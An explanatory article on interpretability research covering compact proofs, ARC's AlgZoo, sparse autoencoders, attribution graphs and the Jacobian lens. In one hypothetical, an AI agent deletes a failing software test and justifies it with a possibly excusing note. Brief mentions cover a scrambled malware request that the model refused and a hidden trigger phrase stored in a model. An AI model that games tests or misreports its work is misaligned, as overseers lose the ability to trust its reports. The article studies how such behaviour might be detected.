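Researchers trained small transformers, with one attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. But the proof is very long, and with ten numbers it would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

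A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which is valid only if the network gets them right for the same reason. An explanation can supply that reason. In these networks, the head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it. For all inputs whose largest number is 50, a proof can take the smaller number that would draw the most attention away from 50, assume that the others draw just as much, and show that the network still outputs 50. This avoids checking every combination of smaller numbers, but it works only if the head behaves as the explanation says. A proof based on a wrong explanation will fail or guarantee very little, so nobody has to rely on the analyst's judgement.

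The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. But the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks had.

The team blames the weak guarantees on small errors that have no apparent structure. A weight matrix might consist of a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", plus a small error in every entry. If 100 unrelated errors each shift the result by 0.01 in one direction or the other, most of them cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof that doesn't examine the errors individually must allow for all 100 shifting the result the same way, for a total of 1. The problem gets worse when the errors pass through several matrices. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that the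 analyst overlooked part of the mechanism or that they found all of it but couldn't bound the errors.

The test has nevertheless exposed a gap in earlier explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that combine shuffles of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the existing explanations, including the one in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They then found structure that the earlier work had missed, which let them prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, about three times faster than by checking every input. They had no such guarantee for the rest.

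### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without requiring a proof. The estimate may assume that unrelated errors roughly cancel, as long as it turns out to be close. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks for testing such methods. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

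All three networks that ARC discusses in detail find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons, h, after each number x:

new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position. For lists of two numbers, the task is simply to find the smaller one, and a network with two neurons can do it perfectly. ARC built one by hand in which the neurons end up holding

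neuron 1 = ReLU(second number − first number)

neuron 2 = ReLU(first number − second number)

For the list (3, 5), the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first position's score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which is 2. The second position's score is neuron 2 minus neuron 1, which is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The trained network with 10 parameters does nearly the same thing, but its weights aren't perfectly balanced, so it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. ARC derived that error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas measuring it by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

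ARC also defines full understanding, using a method it calls surprise accounting. An explanation's total surprise, measured in bits, grows whenever the explanation depends on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise. Depending on whether a number is positive or negative adds one bit. Depending on two numbers agreeing to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because a coincidence that close would have a probability of about 1 in 2¹¹. ARC's explanation of the smallest of the three networks has a total surprise of about 40 bits. The explanation is complete if that total is no more than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the weights, and ARC thinks it plausibly is. A list of every weight would fail this test for most networks, because each weight would count as a separate surprise.

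The explanation works by cases. A neuron's ReLU is either off, giving zero, or on, letting the total through. Once someone knows which ones are on at each step, all that remains is multiplication and addition. The difficulty is the number of possible patterns. Every neuron can be on or off at every step, and there is one step for each number in the list, so the maximum is 2 to the power of neurons × list length:

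| List length | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | On/off patterns, at most | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 4,096 | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | about 10⁴⁸ | No |

Many of these patterns never occur, but the largest of the three networks still has far too many to check individually. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several cases with one calculation. ARC's estimate was about as efficient as sampling (running the network on random lists and counting the errors).

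For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for features instead. Two of the neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. On the list 3, 7, 5, one of them holds the largest number before the latest one, and the other holds any increase:

| After reading | Previous largest | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Three other neurons build on these to compute quantities such as the largest number excluding one particular entry. The remaining 11 neurons are mostly too densely connected to separate in this way. ARC used the same idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, but it needed 22 neurons, and ARC hasn't managed to match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. So ARC understands one way to do the task and part of how the trained network does it.

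ARC challenged others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. This is a demanding standard because sampling takes little compute. A thousand random lists are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.7 percentage points.

### Attempts since January 2026

Several people started on the network within days. One described four of its neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits those neurons' activations with an R² of 0.992, but it leaves most of the other neurons unexamined. Another person found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so the network doesn't contain a small circuit that performs the task by itself. Setting every number except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that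 the network can compare two numbers but the other eight interfere. After a large number arrives, the on/off pattern stays fairly stable, which could make the astronomical number of cases manageable because runs of steps collapse into one multiplication.

These advances improve the description of the network, but an estimate of its accuracy must also account for interference from the other eight numbers. In June 2026, ARC still described estimates from the weights of trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". It has turned to networks with random weights and plans to adapt the methods to training one step at a time.

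Random networks have no learned mechanism to find, but they consist entirely of the kind of irregularity that weakened the compact proofs, so learning to handle them could remove a large obstacle. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that tracks the mean, the spread and more detailed statistics of the activations through each layer. For wide networks, it needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The saving in time may be smaller, because a small fraction of those operations takes up most of the running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that researchers can also train a network using such estimates, though not yet as well as by ordinary training.

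The method breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. The first phase of the contest used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. A contestant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that carefully designed sampling still outperformed formulas in that phase. This is one participant's account, and ARC's formulas should be weakest at 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the next phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026. The formulas should do better on these wider, shallower networks.

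Even a complete explanation of a network might be unreadable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it. ARC contrasts this with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek.

### How the difficulty grows

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition has over 200,000, about 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC failed to fully explain. But the same few formulas apply to all 113 numbers it works with, and mathematicians had long since worked out the theory of those formulas. The AlgZoo network finds the second-largest number in a list, a task with no comparable theory, and it seems to handle different positions and orders in different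 ways.

Researchers also judged the explanations of these networks by different standards. By the standards of most circuit research, five neurons with clean formulas and a hand-built network that scores 99% would have been a respectable result. ARC counts this result as a failure because ARC can't use it to derive the trained network's accuracy. The explanation of modular addition might look less complete if ARC applied the same standard to it.

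Depth is a problem for every method that tries to account for a whole network. Each additional step multiplies the number of cases to check, can amplify small errors and makes ARC's statistical formulas less accurate. Width is less of a problem, at least in random networks, where the irregularities of many neurons average out. Large language models are both wide and deep, and training has shaped their weights in ways that the formulas for random networks don't cover.

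ARC argues that because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, understanding these tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. But a full account of a language model would only have to explain how that model finds the second-largest number, and its method may be tidier. In a network with 16 neurons, each neuron has to do several jobs at once, while a larger network can use separate neurons for them, as Cammarata found when he retrained an image model at different sizes. Tiny networks could therefore be unusually hard to explain for their size. However, a language model also has to do many other things, most of them less well defined than putting numbers in order.

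## How much of a large language model has been explained

Researchers have measured how much of a large language model's features, activations and predictions they can account for, and how often they succeed when they try to explain a prompt. The results range from about 3% to about 80%. Researchers can't combine them into one percentage because they are shares of different things, with no known way to convert between them. All of the results are compatible with researchers having explained only a small part of any large model.

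### Counting features

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used SAEs to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amodei has guessed that even a small model may represent a billion or more concepts. If both numbers were right and each feature matched one concept, the researchers would have found at most about 3% of the model's features.

Feature counts from dictionaries of different sizes probably don't measure the same things. Features split as a dictionary grows, so the number of features partly depends on the dictionary's size. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features in larger dictionaries seemed to be narrower. A person might call this one concept,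 but a count of dictionary entries would include it several times.

Bushnaq raises the more basic problem that a model's features may not form a single list. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, so that "elephant" is a particular setting of all 50. Some circuits read the direction for elephants to look up facts about them, while others read the direction for size, which also applies to houses and economies. With a dictionary of animals, the circuits for animal facts look simple, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections. A dictionary of attributes simplifies the size circuit, but then each fact about elephants has 50 connections. Merging the dictionaries doesn't help, because each already accounts for the whole activation, so together they would count everything twice.

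A commenter replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that the model has circuits for those combinations, and that an analyst who works only with attributes will struggle to recognise those circuits. If he is right, the number of features in this model (50, 1,000 or 1,050) depends on which circuit someone is trying to explain, so a percentage of "all features" has no fixed denominator.

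### What the dictionaries miss

Researchers can estimate what an SAE misses without counting features, by inserting it into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Among the results Bushnaq used to estimate this loss, the best came from an SAE with 16 million entries that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. For other SAEs, Bushnaq thought the figure might be a hundredth or lower. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Following a circuit through the network requires SAEs at many layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

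The SAE may have missed more or less than nine-tenths of what the model does, even though its effect on performance was equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the training compute. The share could be smaller because the last improvements in a model's predictions take the most compute. It could be larger because, as a participant in the same discussion suggested, destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could leave its predictions much the same if the remaining 5% were enough for the most common cases. On that view, an explanation could preserve a large model's outputs while covering very little of the model.

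Training methods have since improved. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that adding a brief final stage of training that also rewards the SAE for preserving the model's predictions significantly reduces the rise in loss. Tigges and colleagues also kept the rise in loss small while using only a fraction of a model's neurons. Their result shows how few neurons the model needs for each token, but it doesn't explain what those neurons do.

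### Building an attribution graph

A dictionary lists the parts of a computation without showing how they interact. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the interactions that lead to a single token. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph, and they build it as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads what goes into a neuron layer and predicts what the neurons will add to the running record. Each of its features can also contribute to the predicted output of every later neuron layer. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention heads.
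2. They run the original model on one prompt. Wherever the features fail to predict what the neurons add, they put the difference back as an error term. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they make the replacement model's output on this prompt exactly match the original's.
3. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each head moves from each position, and hold them fixed.
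4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns and a rescaling step held fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight.
5. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, then group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. They test the resulting hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

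Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 3.0 to the "Texas" feature's input. If a "state" feature adds 0.4 and the error terms add 0.6, the total input is 4.0, and features supply 85% of it. The graph shows where the 3.0 and the 0.4 came from, but not where the 0.6 came from.

The error terms force the replacement model's outputs to match the original's, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tested a replacement model without error terms, built for a small 18-layer language model. To exclude easy cases, they used text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's 50% of the time. Including the easy cases would presumably have raised this figure without improving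 the explanation.

The largest dictionary for the small model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, where 0% would be perfect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active on each token.

They also score each graph's completeness, which is the share of input that comes from features rather than error terms, with more weight on the parts that affect the output most. A perfect score is 1, unlike in the circuit formula of the same name. One example graph from the small model scored 0.80. The same graph scored 0.61 on a stricter measure, which counts only the influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. Gaps accumulate along a chain, so if features supplied 80% of the input at every step, only 51% of the influence along a three-step chain would be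 free of error terms (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

People can't read a full graph, which may have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Simplifying it costs coverage, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Their default setting leaves 55 nodes. The diagrams they publish are simpler still, and they chose not to score those, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about maths.

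### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised it from a similar sentence.

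The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital then activated features for saying "Austin". Other connections ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers tested this by suppressing each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

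This is good evidence for the Texas step, because Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and changing it changed the answer as predicted. The shortcut is less certain, because the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" could instead be a longer chain that the transcoder has flattened. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of such flattening. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, information about Copenhagen passed through seven features in a row, whereas the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer.

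The two-step diagram also leaves a lot out. A feature near the end of the network makes "Austin" less likely when the model is about to say it. Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this and suspect they regulate confidence, but aren't sure. One of the "Texas" features normally responds to text about the state's law and government, which has no obvious bearing on the question. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the graph can't show why the heads moved information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

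### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a share of the prompts they chose, not of the model, and they say that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since built their own versions of the method for small open models, so others can now examine how it behaves outside Anthropic.

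Treating attention patterns as fixed can leave out the most interesting part of an explanation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the useful part, which is that an attention head found the word that followed "Aunt" last time. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had matched B, which was 1945, to the question.

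Error terms can hide even more. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled letters and odd capitalisation. The model refused, but they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. Dictionaries are trained on ordinary text, so they are likely to do worst on strange text like this.

The graphs also show only active features, but a model's output may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If the model invents a fact about someone, this may be because these features were inactive when they should have been active. Researchers have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to examine, for instance by comparing the prompt with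 a similar one about an unknown person.

Feature labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled many features when judging them from examples of text. One feature that seemed to respond to sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most subjects can't be checked this way, and the researchers expect worse mistakes for something like degrees of refusal.

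Their tests of the replacement model as a whole suggest that it is reliable only over short distances. They made the same change in the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew quickly in later layers. To test individual explanations, they usually changed whole groups of features, and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that Texas matters to the answer, but they are too coarse to confirm every connection in a graph.

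### From one token to a long task

An attribution graph explains one token, given all the text before it. In a long task, the model wrote much of that text itself. If an AI agent deletes a failing software test, the graph for the delete command might lead back to the agent's earlier note that the test was out of date. An investigator needs another graph to find out why the agent wrote the note, and that graph might lead to text from outside the model, such as a search result or an error message. Both graphs could be accurate and still not show whether the agent believed the note or was making an excuse.

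When the method succeeds, Lindsey and colleagues usually form an overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that rate, analyzing one graph for each of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. An agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens on one task.

A single graph can sometimes explain more than the choice of the next word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" activated before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had used the graph to find a plan that shaped a whole line, although they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. A plan that an agent revises over several hours,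 partly in written notes, would be much harder to find this way.

In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson tried to make long texts easier to interpret. Ordinary SAE features describe one token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret. They instead averaged the activations over each user or model turn and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

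An AI judge preferred the turn-level features to token-level features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. However, it could pick out a turn from a set of ten only 74% of the time using turn-level features, compared with 95% using token-level features. Averaging makes the general character of a long answer easier to see, but it discards the order of events, which is needed to explain how the model reached the answer.

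### Translating activations into words

Other tools translate an activation into words without building a graph. An activation oracle, a method from December 2025, is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could give it an activation from the middle of a conversation and ask whether the other model represents the conversation as a test. The training is supervised, meaning it uses examples with known answers, so researchers can check the oracle's accuracy on examples they held back.

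This check is weakest for the questions investigators most want to ask, because nobody knows the answers. An oracle can also produce a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the activation. If "yes" was usually the right answer to questions about testing in its training data, it may output "yes" regardless of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that describe activations in free text carry this added risk of confabulation. Investigators can test for this by asking the same question about an activation from unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activation.

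The Jacobian lens gives a list of single words instead of an answer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when someone slightly changes each input. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the running record at one position would alter the final record at that position and every later one. They then averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix per layer, J, which they apply to an activation, h:

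lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's matrix for turning the final record into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

Because the lens averages effects across texts, it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. If a small change in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of four texts, the average is 2, and the lens links that direction to "spider". If a small change in another direction raises the score by 4 in one text, lowers it by 4 in another and has no effect in the other two, the average is 0. The lens then misses this direction, even though it changes the score in half the texts.

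In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the model's output.

To check that such readings reflect something the model uses, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the lens showed "soccer", they swapped the lens's direction for "soccer" with its direction for "rugby", and the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but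 swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

This result also shows why the size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its contents. If 6–7% of a representation can carry most of what the model outputs about a concept, the 21.7% that the transcoder missed in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be unimportant detail or include the reason for an answer.

The patterns the lens can express account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. When the researchers removed the strongest of these patterns, the model lost most of its ability to answer questions that need several steps of reasoning, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. The lens therefore misses much of the model's processing, and it might also miss a harmful behavior that training has made automatic.

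### When the lens is wrong

The lens always returns a ranked list of words, even when there is nothing useful to find. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones either. Someone who looks through enough lists can find a suggestive word by chance. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to name, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them.

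Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and reproduced its central claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and give many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. *J-Lens* also tested the lens on GPT-2 and reports that it did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to earlier layers without correcting for the differences between them. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in the other studies, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

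The October 2026 version, the J++ lens, addresses some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted activations into groups, changed how they calculate the Jacobians by using a technique from another variant, the R-lens, and filtered out words that tend to appear for no good reason. It also outperformed the R-lens, but it still applies one matrix per layer and returns single tokens, so it can't show how concepts fit together.

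### Reading a value and explaining a calculation

Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithm that computes them, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first category. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise has separate chapters on circuits and on tools for reading intermediate representations.

For 36 + 59, a lens might show "95" in a late layer regardless of how the model computed it, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several routes at once. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer, others compute the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two combine to give 95. Other researchers started from how language models represent numbers and found signs of the clock method that small networks use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think the two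 accounts largely describe the same process, but they don't know which is the simplest way to divide it up.

Readings can still provide evidence about a calculation, especially when researchers change them. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the lens shows "France" before "Paris". Nanda considered whether the model might skip the intermediate step and just combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city. If so, swapping out "France" and swapping out "Paris" should work about equally well in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept worked much better, which suggests that the model does take an intermediate step. In Nanda's replication, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the evidence there is less clear.

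Even a clean result of this kind would leave most of the calculation unexplained. It would show that the model represents France as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Paris", but not how the neurons get from champagne to France, or what the model would do with a drink that two countries claim to have invented.

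## Limits that better tools would not remove

Better dictionaries and lenses could close many gaps in current explanations of large models, but some might remain however good the tools became. A network may store too much arbitrary information to summarise, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, and finding its circuits may take too much computation.

### Facts that can't be shortened

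The argument from size starts with facts that can't be worked out from other facts. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A model that answers both questions has to store both answers, and any explanation that predicts both has to contain them too. No notation can shorten every list of n yes-or-no answers, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists and only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits. If the answers are arbitrary, hardly any list can be shortened by much.

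*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a more general theorem, that an explanation that reproduces a model exactly can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish how long that program is. The network that learned modular addition has over 200,000 parameters, but one line of code can give the same answers. Supporting the size argument therefore requires evidence about how much arbitrary information models can hold.

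In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so a sequence carries 704. The tokens are random, so a model can only memorise them. The researchers then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the trained model. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the model has stored the other 10.

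The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total that each model stored levelled off. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, which for a model with a billion parameters would be

1,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 billion bits = 450 megabytes

This extrapolates a long way, since the largest models in the experiment had 20 million parameters, but it has some indirect support. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how reliably someone could tell whether a text was in a model's training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three datasets of different sizes, and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. However, the number of bits per parameter depends on the task and the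 kind of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers memorising random labels, which would give 98 megabytes.

An ordinary model of that size contains less than 450 megabytes of arbitrary information. When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share and stored less about each passage. Large models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that text.

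Models do seem unable to compress obscure facts, though. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be derived, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. If about 500 years are plausible, each answer takes about 9 bits, so 400 million of them would fill 450 megabytes. Larger models answered more of the questions, but among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. Li cites an estimate that, over a similar period, the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halved every three and a half months. Better training apparently makes skills more compact, but not facts. Li chose only facts that can't be derived, so the results don't show how much of a model consists of them.

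### Explaining storage without listing the facts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup to five neuron layers, with about 50,000 neurons, but couldn't explain how those layers did it. All 1,500 answers would fit into roughly 300 bytes, since a choice among three sports takes about 1.6 bits.

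The team came to suspect that there was little to find beyond the list. Explaining a circuit usually means finding intermediate steps that apply to many inputs, such as detecting an edge in a picture. Pure memorisation has no useful steps like this, because being called George doesn't determine which sport someone plays. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on for all 1,500 names. The network adds up many such lists so that the right sport gets the highest total. According to the team, the only way to describe this in meaningful steps is to write out the whole table.

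Many tasks combine rules with memorisation. A model that forms English plurals can mostly add -s, but it has to memorise "children". Researchers who found the rule inside the network would still need a list of exceptions. Some skills may also be hard to summarise. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that people have long tried to distil the game of Go into instructional books, largely without success, and a network that plays it well may have no compact description either. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but producing the trained network also requires its training data.

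One reply is that people can understand how a model stores and retrieves facts without listing them. Bushnaq compares today's researchers to a 17th-century scholar faced with a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs to understand combustion engines but doesn't need a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq would like to understand language models well enough to write a program that can talk, without training it. The DeepMind team likewise recommends treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with the results.

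Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason for leaving out the leftover list of arbitrary facts. They think an explanation of a network should show how it generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new inputs. Regularities also make a short description possible. On this view, the facts left over from such a description don't need explaining.

The reply works best if the stored facts are separate from the mechanisms that use them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, partly separated them in OLMo-2 7B, another open model. They estimated how much small changes to the weights in different directions would affect the model's predictions, averaged over many texts. Directions that serve only a single memorised passage hardly affect this average, because general mechanisms are what many texts rely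 on. When they removed the directions with little average effect, the model recited far less of its training data. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but could still reason logically and find facts in a text it was given.

The separation is only partial. At one layer, the half of the directions with the least average effect responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The damage to arithmetic also complicates any attempt to set the memorised part aside. Arithmetic follows rules, but Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model relies on narrow, specialised directions for it.

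Some readers of Bushnaq's comparison doubted that a language model has anything like a combustion engine. One was unsure whether researchers who work upwards from a model's parts could explain how GPT-4 talks without being able to explain arbitrary parts of it accurately, and saw more promise in working from the top down. Another objected to comparing an explanation's length with that of the weights, and proposed comparing it with a record of every calculation the network makes on its training data. For a billion-parameter model reading a trillion tokens, that record would contain about 10²¹ steps. A 450-megabyte table would be far smaller, even if no person could hold it in their head.

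Someone who understands how a model retrieves stored items but hasn't seen the full list can still look up any particular answer by running the model. That is good enough for founding dates, but less reassuring if a stored item is a phrase that changes the model's behaviour, because the person would need to know the phrase to look it up.

### Several explanations that fit the same network

A short explanation may not be the only one that fits. Sparse autoencoders already find different dictionaries in different training runs, but that could be a fault of the tool. The problem also arises in networks so small that researchers can test every input. Consider a network that receives two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

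neuron 1 = ReLU(a + b)

neuron 2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

neuron 3 = ReLU(a − b)

neuron 4 = ReLU(b − a)

Its score is neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3 + neuron 4, and it answers "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
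| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

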